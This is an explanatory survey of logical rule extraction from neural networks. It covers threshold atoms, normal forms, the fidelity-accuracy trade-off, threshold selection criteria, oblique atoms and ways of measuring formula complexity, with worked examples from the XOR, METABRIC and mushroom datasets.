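# Logical rule extraction from neural networks: threshold conditions, logical connectives and the trade-off between accuracy and complexity

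## What rule extraction produces and how it is judged

Rule extraction turns a trained neural network, or a single unit inside one, into a logical formula that people can read. The formula joins simple conditions, such as "this measurement is above 0.5", with *and*, *or* and *not*, and should give the same output as the network as often as possible. Much of the interest in rule extraction comes from fields like medicine. A network may be the most accurate way to classify a tumour, but a doctor who acts on its output will usually want a reason for it, which a long list of numerical weights does not provide.

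A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. The first layer holds the input numbers and the last gives the output, which in this literature is nearly always a class, such as one of two types of tumour. The units in between are called hidden units. Each multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the total. The result is the unit's activation. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples.

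Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gave several reasons why trained networks are hard for people to read. Even the networks of that time had hundreds or thousands of weights. The effect of one input can depend on the values of the others. A concept that a person would recognise is often spread across many hidden units, each of which also helps represent other concepts.

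Craven's thesis also has a network small enough to translate exactly. It has no hidden units, only five true-or-false inputs with the weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and a constant of −9. The output is "true" when the total is above zero. Three rules describe it completely:

- true if x₁ and x₂ and x₃
- true if x₁ and x₂ and not x₅
- true if x₁ and x₃ and not x₅

The second rule requires x₁ and x₂ to be true and x₅ to be false, which gives a total of 6 + 4 − 9 = 1. The input x₃ can only add 4 and x₄ adds nothing, so the output is "true" whatever their values. Without the condition on x₅, the total could fall to −3, and the shorter rule would be wrong. Together, the three rules pick out exactly the 8 of the 32 possible inputs for which the network's output is "true". When a network has hidden units and real-valued inputs, a short exact translation like this is rarely available, so the extracted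 rules usually only approximate the network.

### The parts of a formula

The usual test case is an artificial dataset called XOR, short for "exclusive or". Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, generated 1,000 points, each with ten inputs that take random values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The label is true when exactly one of the first two inputs rounds to 1. The other eight inputs are noise. Since the rule behind the labels is known, anyone can compare an extracted formula with the right answer, which real data seldom allow. The right answer here is:

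(x₁ > 0.5 and not x₂ > 0.5) or (not x₁ > 0.5 and x₂ > 0.5)

An *atom* is a true-or-false condition that compares a number with a threshold. This formula uses two atoms, "x₁ > 0.5" and "x₂ > 0.5". A *literal* is an atom or its negation, counted each time it appears, so the formula has four literals. Literals joined by "and" form a *clause*, and the formula has two clauses. A formula that joins clauses with "or" is in *disjunctive normal form*, or DNF. Many papers write "term" or "predicate" for an atom or a literal, and "rule" for a clause together with the class it leads to.

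When there are several classes, each has its own clauses, and an input can satisfy clauses for more than one class. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues settle such conflicts by majority vote and give a default label to any input that satisfies no clause.

In the paper that introduced the extraction method ECLAIRE, a network with three hidden layers labelled 96.6% of test points in the XOR data correctly. The rule set ECLAIRE extracted from it was right on 91.8%, but had 87 rules on average, with about three conditions each, where two clauses would have been enough. Two older methods, REM-D and DeepRED, were less accurate and averaged 3,337 and about 9,150 rules. A formula can therefore give nearly the right outputs and still be very different from the right rule, which is one reason many methods minimise a formula's errors plus a penalty on its size.

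### Accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness

A readable model that stands in for the network is a *surrogate*. Its *accuracy* is the share of examples on which it gives the true label. Its *fidelity* is the share on which it gives the same output as the network. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, wrote the two measures side by side, with f_R for the function that the rules compute, f_N for the network's function and h for the correct one:

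fidelity = 1 − Prob[f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x)]

accuracy = 1 − Prob[f_R(x) ≠ h(x)]

The two come apart wherever the network is wrong. Suppose that a network trained on XOR has learned to cut the first input at 0.6 instead of 0.5, and is otherwise perfect. One surrogate copies the mistaken cut and another uses the correct one. Five invented points are enough to separate them:

| x₁ | x₂ | True label | Network | Surrogate with cut at 0.6 | Surrogate with cut at 0.5 |
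|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.20 | true | true | true | true |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | true | true | true | true |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | false | false | false | false |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | false | false | false | false |
| 0.55 | 0.30 | true | false | false | true |

The surrogate with the cut at 0.6 agrees with the network on all five points, including the last, which both mislabel. The surrogate with the cut at 0.5 labels all five correctly, so it disagrees with the network on the last point. Over the whole range of inputs, 10% of points have a first value between 0.5 and 0.6, and the network mislabels all of them. The 0.6 surrogate therefore has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy, while the 0.5 surrogate has 90% fidelity and 100% accuracy.

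Zhou called this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma and traced it to a confusion of two aims. Zhou argued that fidelity is irrelevant for people who extract rules to get an accurate classifier they can read. People who want to know how a particular network works should instead ignore accuracy. For them, a surrogate that outperforms its network is even a bad sign, because it fails to reproduce some of the network's mistakes.

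The XOR results show this effect. ECLAIRE's rules disagreed with the network on 8.6% of points, but their accuracy was only 4.8 percentage points lower. With two classes, either the rules or the network must be right whenever they disagree, so the rules were wrong where the network was right on about 6.7% of points, and right where the network was wrong on about 1.9%. Since the network's own error rate was 3.4%, the rules corrected more than half of its mistakes. This is useful if the goal is a classifier, but it makes the rules a less faithful description of the network.

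In *CGXplain*, Hemker, Shams and Jamnik (2023) found the opposite on credit data from the company FICO, with very high fidelity but rather low accuracy. The network itself did poorly on the task and the rules reproduced its poor performance, so anyone who saw only the accuracy figure would have wrongly blamed the extraction.

*Faithfulness*, a stricter standard than fidelity, is how accurately the surrogate describes what the network computes, including its inner steps and its behaviour on unfamiliar kinds of input. If the third input in the XOR data were always a copy of the first, a rule about the third input could have perfect fidelity even if the network ignored that input. The error would appear only when the two inputs began to differ. Hemker and colleagues point out that related inputs always carry this risk. As a partial check, they rank the inputs by importance for the rules and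 for the network, then measure how much the two rankings overlap.

### Kinds of method and criteria for rules

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, proposed the classification that most later surveys have followed. It sorts methods mainly by how much of the network they use.

*Pedagogical* extraction treats the network as a black box and learns rules from its inputs and outputs, so it works on any classifier. *Decompositional* extraction also uses the weights or the hidden activations. In its classic form it finds rules for each hidden and output unit separately, then combines them until only the inputs remain. Decompositional methods have more information to work with, but the combining step can be very slow, and many of them work only on particular network designs. Andrews and colleagues called mixtures of the two *eclectic*.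 One example is DEDEC. *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (Al Iqbal, 2011) describes it as first inspecting the weights to find which inputs an output depends on, then learning rules about those inputs from examples.

The boundaries between these categories are loose. Zhou classifies the RX method as decompositional, while Hailesilassie (2016), in *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks*, lists it as eclectic. What a method takes from the network is therefore a safer guide than its label.

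Al Iqbal reasonably asks why the pedagogical approach trains a decision tree on a network's outputs when the tree could be trained on the original data. One reason is that the network can label any number of new inputs, while the original data are limited. Craven tested this with TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a decision tree by querying the network. In domains where networks were more accurate than decision trees learned directly from the data, TREPAN's trees were also more accurate than those trees, and about as complex. Al Iqbal's objection still applies where the network is no more accurate than a tree learned from the data.

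It is less clear than the classification suggests whether looking inside the network helps. On XOR, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a standard decision-tree learner on the network's outputs alone. It found no rules, and its fidelity was 53%, little better than chance. They had expected this, and attributed ECLAIRE's 91.4% fidelity to its use of the hidden layers. But Hemker and colleagues later ran a learner based on linear programming on the same task. It recovered nearly the exact thresholds from inputs and outputs alone, and using the hidden layers produced no further rules. So, at least on this dataset, the earlier poor result came from the choice of a tree learner rather than from ignoring the hidden layers.

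The 1995 scheme has five criteria: use of the network's interior, the form of the rules, the range of networks to which a method applies, the computing time it needs, and the quality of the rules. Quality has four parts: accuracy, fidelity, consistency, and comprehensibility. Rules are consistent if they classify test examples in the same way when the training is repeated. Hemker and colleagues ask for a stronger property, stability, which requires repeated extraction from the same network to give the identical rule set. In practice, researchers measure comprehensibility by counting rules and the conditions in them.

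*NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reports an average clause length of 2.7 for its method on a breast cancer task, against 27.8 for CGXplain, the method of Hemker and colleagues, but the second number appears to be a total across all rules. In the same column, ECLAIRE has 263 on XOR, which matches the 87 rules in ECLAIRE's own paper multiplied by their average length of 3.03, and the figures for the other datasets fit in the same way. Dividing CGXplain's 27.8 conditions among its 5.2 rules gives about 5.3 per rule, so NeuroLogic's clauses are shorter by a factor of two rather than ten.

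### A short history

Zhou dates the field to the end of the 1980s, when Stephen Gallant built "connectionist expert systems", programs that gave advice using knowledge stored in a neural network, and added a routine that extracted rules to explain their conclusions. Many methods followed in the 1990s. Thrun (1995), in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, tested candidate rules by working out which ranges of activation they permit in each unit, and Craven and Shavlik published TREPAN soon afterwards. Interest then faded. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), who reviewed 89 papers in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, suspect that this was because interest in neural networks generally had declined. When neural networks became popular again, they had many more layers, and the old methods mostly did not suit them. In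 a review, Hailesilassie found only one method for deep networks, DeepRED, which its developer thought might be the first. REM-D, ECLAIRE and CGXplain built on that work. In 2025, Geng and colleagues extracted rules from a transformer (the type of network used in current language models) that sorted Twitter posts into four emotions. As far as they knew, nobody had extracted rules for a transformer's overall behaviour before.

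### The datasets that recur

Besides XOR, three real-world tasks come up repeatedly. The MAGIC task is to distinguish high-energy gamma rays from background radiation in simulated telescope readings. The other two tasks use measurements of gene activity from METABRIC, a collection of data on 1,980 breast cancer patients. The MB-ER task is to classify a tumour as ER+ or ER−, which matters for the choice of treatment, and the MB-HIST task is to classify it as a lobular or a ductal carcinoma. The figures below, including the accuracy of the networks, are from Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues.

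| Dataset | Samples | Inputs | Share of the commonest class | Accuracy of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 1,000 | 10 | 52.6% | 96.6% |
| MAGIC | 19,020 | 10 | 64.8% | 86.3% |
| MB-ER | 1,980 | 1,000 | 76% | 97.9% |
| MB-HIST | 1,695 | 1,004 | 91.3% | 91.2% |

Accuracy is a poor measure on MB-HIST, because a rule that always gave the more common diagnosis would be right 91.3% of the time, slightly more often than the network. It would also beat all four extraction methods that Geng and colleagues compare on this task, the best of which reaches 90.7%. Fidelity is probably not much better, since a network trained on such unbalanced data will give the same answer most of the time. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore prefer the area under the curve that plots hits against false alarms. A constant answer scores 50% on this measure, however unequal the classes are. The network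 scores 88.4% and ECLAIRE's rules 77.4%, a gap of 11 points, while their accuracies differ by only 2.3.

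## Turning features into true-or-false conditions

Every atom has the form "f(x) is above t", where x is the whole input, f turns it into a single number, and t is the threshold. In the XOR formula, f picks out one of the ten inputs. A more elaborate f can make the formula much shorter but each atom harder to read.

### Choices of f

Most methods described so far compare a single input with a threshold, as in "x₁ > 0.5". On a plot of two inputs, such a condition divides the plane with a line parallel to an axis, so papers on decision trees call it axis-parallel.

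An *oblique* atom compares a weighted sum of inputs with a threshold, as in "2x₁ + 3x₂ > 4", so its dividing line can have any slope. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, treats rules on single inputs as a special case of oblique rules, since an oblique atom with only one non-zero weight depends on a single input.

The function f can also be nonlinear. Dhebar and Deb (2020), in *Interpretable Rule Discovery Through Bilevel Optimization of Split-Rules of Nonlinear Decision Trees*, use a weighted sum of up to three terms, each a product of powers of the inputs, such as x₁²/x₂. The grammar that Geng and colleagues use for NeuroLogic also allows trigonometric functions. Some nonlinear quantities are familiar to people. The body mass index is a person's weight divided by the square of their height, and "body mass index above 30" is easier to grasp than a list of separate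 limits on weight and height. Taking logarithms turns it into an oblique atom:

log(weight) − 2 log(height) > log(30)

In *Sparse Oblique Rule Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles* (2026), Behzadimanesh, Le Bodic and colleagues used this technique to learn a condition on body mass index from US health survey data, as part of a model of diabetes risk.

Finally, f can be the activation of a hidden unit. In the first hidden layer, this amounts to an oblique atom. The activation function is usually non-decreasing, so the activation is above t exactly when the unit's weighted sum is above some other number. That sum is usually long, though, because it gives a weight to every input. In later layers, f is everything the network computes up to that unit, and "h > 0.4", where h is the unit's activation, is only shorthand for a condition on that whole computation. *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*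 (2021) builds oblique atoms out of hidden activations, with few non-zero weights in each atom so that people can still inspect them.

A wider choice of f makes the best atom harder to find. Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg, in *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*, count n·d different ways to split n examples with d inputs using a single-input atom, and up to 2ᵈ·C(n, d) ways using an oblique one, where C(n, d) is the number of ways to choose d of the n examples. For the XOR data, with 1,000 examples and ten inputs, these numbers are 10,000 and about 2.7 × 10²⁶. A computer can easily try all the single-input splits, but not all the oblique ones.

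### Choosing the threshold

Once f is fixed, the next step is to choose a threshold t that separates the examples well. Suppose a hidden unit has activations of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 on four members of a class, and 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.0 on four other examples. No threshold separates the two groups perfectly, because 0.7 lies within the class's range.

Geng and colleagues use a measure called *purity*, which is the share of class members at or above t plus the share of other examples below it. A perfect threshold scores 2, while a unit unrelated to the class scores about 1.

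*Information gain* is the amount by which an atom reduces uncertainty about the class. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a group in which a share p of the examples belongs to the class, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit for an even mixture and 0 for a group of only one kind. The gain is the entropy of all the examples together, minus the average entropy of the two parts, weighted by their sizes. A threshold of 0.4 puts the four class members and the 0.7 in the upper part, and the other three examples in the lower part:

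gain = H(4/8) − (5/8) H(4/5) − (3/8) H(0) ≈ 1 − 0.45 − 0 = 0.55 bits

The other thresholds do worse on both measures:

| t | Class members at or above t | Others below t | Purity | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1.25 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.7 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1.75 | 0.55 |
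| 0.3 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1.25 | 0.14 |

Both criteria give a threshold of 0.4, although any value above 0.3 and up to 0.4 would split these examples the same way. The criteria can also differ. Suppose each of the four other activations occurred ten times, which is about as unbalanced as the MB-HIST data. Purity would still give 0.4, because it uses shares within each group. Information gain would give 0.8, where the gain is 0.176 bits, compared with 0.165 at 0.4. The 0.8 threshold misses half the class but excludes all forty other examples.

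Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, use information gain to choose thresholds in two stages. They first choose the threshold for a hidden unit that gives the most information about the network's output. Then, for each unit that feeds into it, they choose the threshold that gives the most information about the resulting atom. In a network that classifies pictures of clothing, they set the threshold for unit 96 at 0.0004. Its information gain was the highest of the 784 units in its group but still only 0.015, so the atom alone gives almost no information about the network's output. The procedure also gives a unit a different threshold for each later unit it helps to explain, so "unit 5 is active" could be true in one rule and false in another for the same picture. A reader could easily overlook this.

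A simpler option is to fix the possible thresholds in advance. Hemker and colleagues divide the range of each input into bins before they search for rules, and only the bin edges can serve as thresholds. This keeps the list of possible atoms short, but the rules can be inaccurate if the bins are too wide. With three equal bins on the XOR data, the edges would be at 1/3 and 2/3. Moving both thresholds in the XOR formula from 1/2 to 1/3 makes it mislabel 28% of points. Each atom is then wrong for a sixth of the points, and the label is wrong whenever exactly one atom is wrong.

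### Richer atoms and shorter formulas

Suppose that the two inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and that the right label is true when x₁ + x₂ is above 1. On a plot, the true region is the half of the unit square above a diagonal line. A single oblique atom describes it exactly. Atoms on single inputs can only approximate the diagonal with a staircase, as Murthy and colleagues illustrate. With two steps, the formula is:

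(x₂ > 0.75) or (x₁ > 0.5 and x₂ > 0.25)

A regular staircase with k steps, each 1/k wide, needs one clause per step. The first clause has one literal, because its condition on x₁, "x₁ > 0", is practically always true and can be left out. The others have two, which makes 2k − 1 literals. If the diagonal crosses each step at its midpoint, it leaves a small triangle of wrongly labelled points on either side. The two short sides of each triangle are 1/(2k) long, so its area is 1/(8k²), and the 2k triangles together cover 1/(4k) of the square.

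Two steps therefore give an error of 12.5%, and reducing the error to 1% takes 25 clauses with 49 literals in total. Uneven steps hardly help, since the best staircase with 24 clauses is still wrong on 1/98 of the square, slightly more than 1%. With three inputs in the sum, the boundary is a sloping plane, and a regular staircase needs k² clauses instead of k.

Dhebar and Deb found a similar contrast with nonlinear atoms. On four test problems, their method nearly always needed just one atom, in which inputs appeared two or three times. A standard decision tree needed 11 to 31 single-input conditions and was less accurate on new data, at 89% to 95% compared with about 99% for their method. They designed these problems themselves, so the contrast is probably greater than it would be on ordinary data.

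### The complexity inside an atom

If every atom counts as one literal, a short formula is easy to get. For example, "the network's output is above 0.5" is a formula with one literal and 100% fidelity, but it explains nothing. Oblique and nonlinear atoms can also hide complexity inside a single literal, though less completely. Murthy and colleagues noted that an oblique tree may have fewer leaves than an axis-parallel one and still contain more information, because each of its tests is more complex.

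Dhebar, Deb and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees*, provide a good example. They extracted rules from a controller that drives an underpowered car up a hill, choosing at each moment whether to accelerate, slow down or do nothing. Two atoms were enough to match the controller's choice in about 92% of cases, and a car driven by the rules reached its goal in 99.8% of runs. But one of the atoms is

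|0.96 − 0.63/x² + 0.28/v − 0.22xv| ≤ 0.36

where x and v are the car's rescaled position and velocity. Few people could look at this and tell when the car will slow down.

A penalty can account for this by including the complexity inside each atom. Dhebar and Deb count the non-zero exponents, so the atom above has a count of 4 (one for x², one for v and two for xv). Their method looks for the atom with the lowest count that splits the examples cleanly enough. Two random draws from the same side of the split must have at most a 0.05 chance of belonging to different classes, averaged over the two sides. For the eight activations above, even the best threshold gives 0.2, so the search would move on to a more complicated f. The count is a rough measure of complexity because it treats x³ the same as x and ignores the constants and the absolute value.

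Behzadimanesh and colleagues use a fuller count for oblique atoms, which adds up the number of rules, the number of atoms in them, and the number of non-zero weights inside the atoms. By this count, the single atom for the diagonal has a size of 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, while the staircase with 25 clauses has a size of 25 + 49 + 49 = 123. The staircase is therefore about 31 times larger, instead of 49 times.

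To find atoms with few weights, the method fits a weighted sum to the examples with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. It adjusts the penalty until the desired number of nonzero weights remains, then refits those weights without the penalty. It uses examples held back from the fitting to choose how many weights a rule should have, up to five.

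The oblique rules were learned directly from data, not from a network, but comparing them with single-input rules still shows when richer atoms are worth the added complexity. In *Interpretable Representation Learning for Additive Rule Ensembles* (2025), an earlier version of the work, oblique rules were smaller on all ten datasets at the same level of error. For telling forged banknotes from genuine ones, they had a size of 6, against 30 for single-input rules. The results are more mixed in the 2026 paper, where the target was to cut the error of a constant prediction by a given percentage. For a cut of 25%, single-input rules were smaller on six datasets and oblique rules on seven. For a cut of 75%, single-input rules were smaller on one dataset, while on seven the oblique rules were either smaller or the only ones of the two to reach the target. On the banknote data, single-input rules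 had a size of 3 at the lower target and 35 at the higher one, while oblique rules had a size of 5 at both. So a rough rule often needs only single inputs, and oblique atoms become useful when the formula has to be accurate.

Even the fuller count leaves out much of the work of reading an atom. One of the rules for Californian house prices has this condition:

0.52 × income + 0.01 × house age + 0.27 × bedrooms − latitude − 0.98 × longitude ≥ 84.02

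The last two terms together measure how close a house is to the sea, because the coast of California runs roughly from north-west to south-east. Most of the condition therefore concerns income and distance from the coast, which makes sense, but without a map it looks like an arbitrary mixture of quantities. The atom and its five weights count as 6 in the paper's measure of complexity, the same as three single-input atoms, which are much easier to read.

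Behzadimanesh and colleagues acknowledge that their count measures how much there is to remember, not how hard the mental arithmetic is. They suggest making some parts count more than others, or allowing only whole-number weights from −5 to 5, but leave how much each part should count to research on how people think. No reasonable choice would make the staircase simpler than the diagonal line, but in closer cases the choice decides the result. The house-price condition is as complex as three single-input atoms when each weight counts as 1, but if each weight counted as 2, its total would be 11 and theirs would be 9.

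### What a threshold discards

An atom records only which side of the threshold a number is on. With the threshold at 0.4, activations of 0.4 and 0.9 both become "true", but the network may treat them very differently. If the next unit doubles the activation and subtracts 1, for example, it gets −0.2 from the first and 0.8 from the second. A formula that uses only this atom has the same truth value in both cases.

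One remedy is for a satisfied condition to pass on how far the input is beyond the threshold, as in neural rule ensembles, one of the methods in the 2026 comparison. On a dataset of car prices, this method's error averaged 9% of the error of a constant prediction, against 15% for the oblique rules. On the banknote data it did far worse, with 31% against 3%. The results are also harder for a person to work out, because each rule gives a varying number instead of a fixed one.

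A single threshold can also merge different meanings. Some units have activations that range from −1 to 1, and both ends may matter. For example, a unit may be near 0.9 for half of a class, near −0.9 for the other half, and near 0 for everything else. The best single threshold then has a purity of only 1.5, although two thresholds would separate the class perfectly. The absolute value in Dhebar and Deb's atoms handles this case because "|h| > 0.5" is true at both ends. But if the two ends respond to different things, such as praise and insults in a text, that atom merges them, and two separate atoms describe the unit better.

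### How stable a threshold is

Thresholds can also move when the data change. There are 65,536 equally likely ways to draw a new sample of four class members and four others from the eight activations in the worked example, allowing repeats. The purity criterion gives a threshold of 0.4 in only 51% of these samples, 0.6 in 14%, and 0.8 or 0.9 in 15%. In the remaining 20%, a low threshold and a high one are tied. Eight examples are very few, and larger samples give steadier thresholds, but a threshold's position always depends mainly on the examples close to it.

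In a decision tree, a small shift in a threshold near the top can change every split below it, because it changes which examples reach those splits. Hemker and colleagues test stability by repeating the extraction on one network with different random seeds, which detects randomness in the algorithm but not sensitivity to the choice of examples. Preset bins reduce this sensitivity a little, since small changes in the data often leave the chosen bin edge the same. When the chosen edge does change, the threshold moves by at least one bin width.

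## Joining conditions with and, or and not, and counting the size of the result

Once its threshold is fixed, an atom is true or false for each example, and the rest of the formula is ordinary logic. A logical function has several standard forms, and one can be hundreds of times longer than another. The number of rules or conditions therefore depends on the chosen form as well as on what the network does.

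### The main forms

A formula in DNF is true when at least one of its clauses holds. To explain a "true" output, a reader can point to one such clause and ignore the others. Explaining a "false" output takes more work, because the reader has to show that every clause fails.

*Conjunctive normal form*, or CNF, is the mirror image of DNF. It joins literals into groups with "or", then joins the groups with "and". Each group must contain a true literal, so a single failed group explains a "false" output. With p for "x₁ > 0.5" and q for "x₂ > 0.5", the XOR formula in CNF is:

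(p or q) and (not p or not q)

Converting it to DNF works like multiplying out brackets in algebra. There is one clause for each way of taking one literal from every group. This gives four clauses here, but "p and not p" and "q and not q" can never be true, which leaves "p and not q" and "q and not p", the DNF from before.

Negation also turns a DNF into a CNF with the same number of literals, and vice versa, because "not (p and q)" is the same as "not p or not q". A class with a long DNF may therefore have a short description of when an example does *not* belong to it.

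A *decision tree* tests one atom at a time and follows the matching branch until it reaches a labelled leaf. Every path to a "true" leaf is a clause of a DNF, and every path to a "false" leaf gives one group of a CNF. Al Iqbal gives the example of a tree that tests A and then, if A holds, B. The paths "A and B" and "A and not B" both lead to class 1, and "not A" leads to class 2. Class 1 depends only on A, so the test of B is unnecessary, but translating the tree directly into rules keeps it.

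A *rule list* is an ordered series of rules with a default label at the end. The first rule whose clause holds decides the output. Each later rule applies only where all the earlier ones fail, so readers can't interpret it on its own. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec in which people described a model's behaviour faster and more accurately from an unordered rule set than from a rule list.

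An *M-of-N rule* holds when at least M of its N literals are true. Such rules suit neural networks because a unit with several similar weights responds when enough of the corresponding inputs are on, no matter which. Towell and Shavlik's MofN algorithm therefore sorts a unit's weights into groups of similar size before it looks for rules. The three rules for Craven's five-input network, with nine literals in total, are equivalent to "x₁ and at least 2 of (x₂, x₃, not x₅)", which has four.

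### Short in one form, long in another

The table gives the smallest possible size of four functions in three of these forms. The first two functions use ten pairs of atoms, a₁ and b₁ up to a₁₀ and b₁₀.

| Function | DNF | CNF | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both atoms are true in at least one of ten pairs | 10 clauses, 20 literals | 1,024 groups, 10,240 literals | 2,047 leaves |
| At least one atom is true in each of ten pairs | 1,024 clauses, 10,240 literals | 10 groups, 20 literals | 2,047 leaves |
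| At least 5 of 13 atoms are true | 1,287 clauses, 6,435 literals | 715 groups, 6,435 literals | 2,002 leaves |
| An odd number of ten atoms is true (parity) | 512 clauses, 5,120 literals | 512 groups, 5,120 literals | 1,024 leaves |

The function "(a₁ and b₁) or (a₂ and b₂) or … or (a₁₀ and b₁₀)" is already in DNF, with one group for each pair. Its CNF needs a group for every way of taking one atom from each pair, which makes 2¹⁰ groups. A decision tree for this function is also large, because it has to check the other nine pairs on one branch if a₁ is false, and again on a separate branch if a₁ is true and b₁ is false. Each further pair therefore roughly doubles the size of the tree.

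A rule list can express each of the first two functions with ten rules and a default. It can also be short where DNF and CNF are both long. Suppose there are 20 pairs of atoms, and the label is true when both atoms are true in at least one of the first ten pairs, unless both are true in at least one of the other ten. A rule list that starts with the ten exceptions needs 20 rules with 40 literals in total. The shortest DNF has 10,240 clauses of 12 literals each, because every clause has to rule out all ten exceptions.

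In DNF, the 5-of-13 function needs one clause for each way of choosing five atoms from thirteen. In CNF, it needs one group for each way of choosing nine atoms, and each group requires at least one of its nine atoms to be true. There are fewer groups than clauses, but each group is longer, and both forms have the same total number of literals. As an M-of-N rule, the function needs 13 literals and the number 5.

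Parity is the worst case for DNF. Changing any one atom changes the label, so a clause that left out an atom would cover examples of both kinds. Each clause must therefore include all ten atoms, and can cover only one of the 512 combinations with an odd number of true atoms. The DNF needs 512 clauses, or 5,120 literals. M-of-N rules reduce this to 100 literals with the condition "at least 1 but not at least 2, or at least 3 but not at least 4", and so on up to ten. Defining intermediate results reduces it further, to 36 literals. The first result is true when exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is true, the next when exactly one of that result and x₃ is true, and so on, which takes nine definitions of four literals each.

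A huge DNF is therefore weak evidence that a network does something complicated. The network may only be counting, which DNF expresses very badly.

### Boolean minimisation

Rule extraction often begins with a record of which atoms are true for each example. Suppose a class produces three patterns on four hidden units, 1111, 1110 and 1101, where each digit shows whether one of the atoms p₁ to p₄ is true. Writing one clause per pattern gives three clauses and 12 literals:

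- p₁ and p₂ and p₃ and p₄
- p₁ and p₂ and p₃ and not p₄
- p₁ and p₂ and not p₃ and p₄

*Boolean minimisation* looks for a shorter formula with the same truth values. Its basic step is to merge two clauses that differ only in whether one atom is true. The first two clauses differ only in p₄, so they merge into "p₁ and p₂ and p₃". The first and third differ only in p₃ and merge into "p₁ and p₂ and p₄". Using the first clause twice is allowed, since repeating a clause does not change the formula. The result is a DNF with 6 literals:

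(p₁ and p₂ and p₃) or (p₁ and p₂ and p₄)

No DNF for these patterns is shorter. Taking the shared part out of the brackets leaves 4 literals:

p₁ and p₂ and (p₃ or p₄)

This is no longer a DNF, but it is a CNF with three groups, two of which contain a single literal.

An exact minimiser repeats the merging step until no clause can lose another literal, then picks the smallest set of the resulting clauses that covers every pattern. The number of candidate clauses can grow exponentially with the number of atoms, and choosing the smallest set is also a hard problem, so most programs use shortcuts. Al Iqbal's extraction method, HERETIC, ends by running the rules through one such program, Espresso. Al Iqbal considers this step essential because the combined rules would otherwise be as hard to understand as the network.

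The formula can shrink further if some patterns never occur. The examples above might never produce the pattern 1100, in which p₁ and p₂ are true and p₃ and p₄ are false. The minimiser may then give 1100 either label. Labelling it "true" allows all four patterns that start with 11 to merge into "p₁ and p₂". The shorter formula has the same fidelity on the examples, but it will output "true" for any later input that produces 1100, whatever the network outputs.

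This is safe when the pattern is impossible. If two atoms are "h > 0.4" and "h > 0.7", for example, the second can never be true without the first. The minimiser can shorten "h > 0.4 and h > 0.7" to "h > 0.7" only if it is given this fact. But a pattern may also be missing just because the dataset is small. With 15 atoms there are 32,768 patterns, and 1,000 examples can show at most about 3% of them.

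Pruning clauses has the same effect even if nobody marks patterns as free. In their work on Twitter posts, Geng and colleagues start with clauses of 15 literals and keep fewer than five per clause on average. A clause with five literals leaves the other ten atoms unconstrained, so it covers 1,024 patterns, many of which probably never occurred in the data.

### Measures of size

Researchers use several measures of a formula's size:

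- The *number of clauses* is how many separate rules there are to read.
- The *total number of literals* counts every condition each time it appears.
- The *average clause length* is the number of literals divided by the number of clauses.
- The *depth* of a decision tree is the largest number of tests that any example can need.
- The *number of leaves* is how many different paths the tree contains.
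- The *description length* is the number of bits needed to write down the formula, plus the bits needed to correct its errors.

These measures can rank formulas in opposite orders. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) gives two rule sets for recognising poisonous mushrooms, learned from a dataset of 8,124 mushrooms. Both cover all 3,916 poisonous mushrooms and none of the edible ones. One mostly uses single conditions, such as a foul odour, while the other combines up to seven conditions on features such as the gills, the veil and the stalk.

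| Measure | Set with short rules | Set with long rules |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clauses | 11 | 7 |
| Total literals | 13 | 35 |
| Average clause length | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| Description length in a simple code | 104 bits | 280 bits |

The set with long rules has fewer clauses but is larger by every other measure. The code in the last row assumes 128 possible conditions, so naming one takes 7 bits, and an eighth bit marks whether the rule ends there. Neither set needs bits for errors. Without rules, listing which mushrooms are poisonous would take about 8,100 bits.

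A short description is not always easy to follow. Fürnkranz and colleagues mention a joke about route directions that tell the driver to take every left turn except those onto prime-numbered highways or streets named after presidents. The directions are short, but the driver would have to work hard at every junction.

Trees of the same depth can also have very different numbers of leaves. A tree for "at least one of ten atoms is true" can stop at the first true atom, so it has a depth of 10 but only 11 leaves. A tree for the parity of ten atoms has the same depth but 1,024 leaves.

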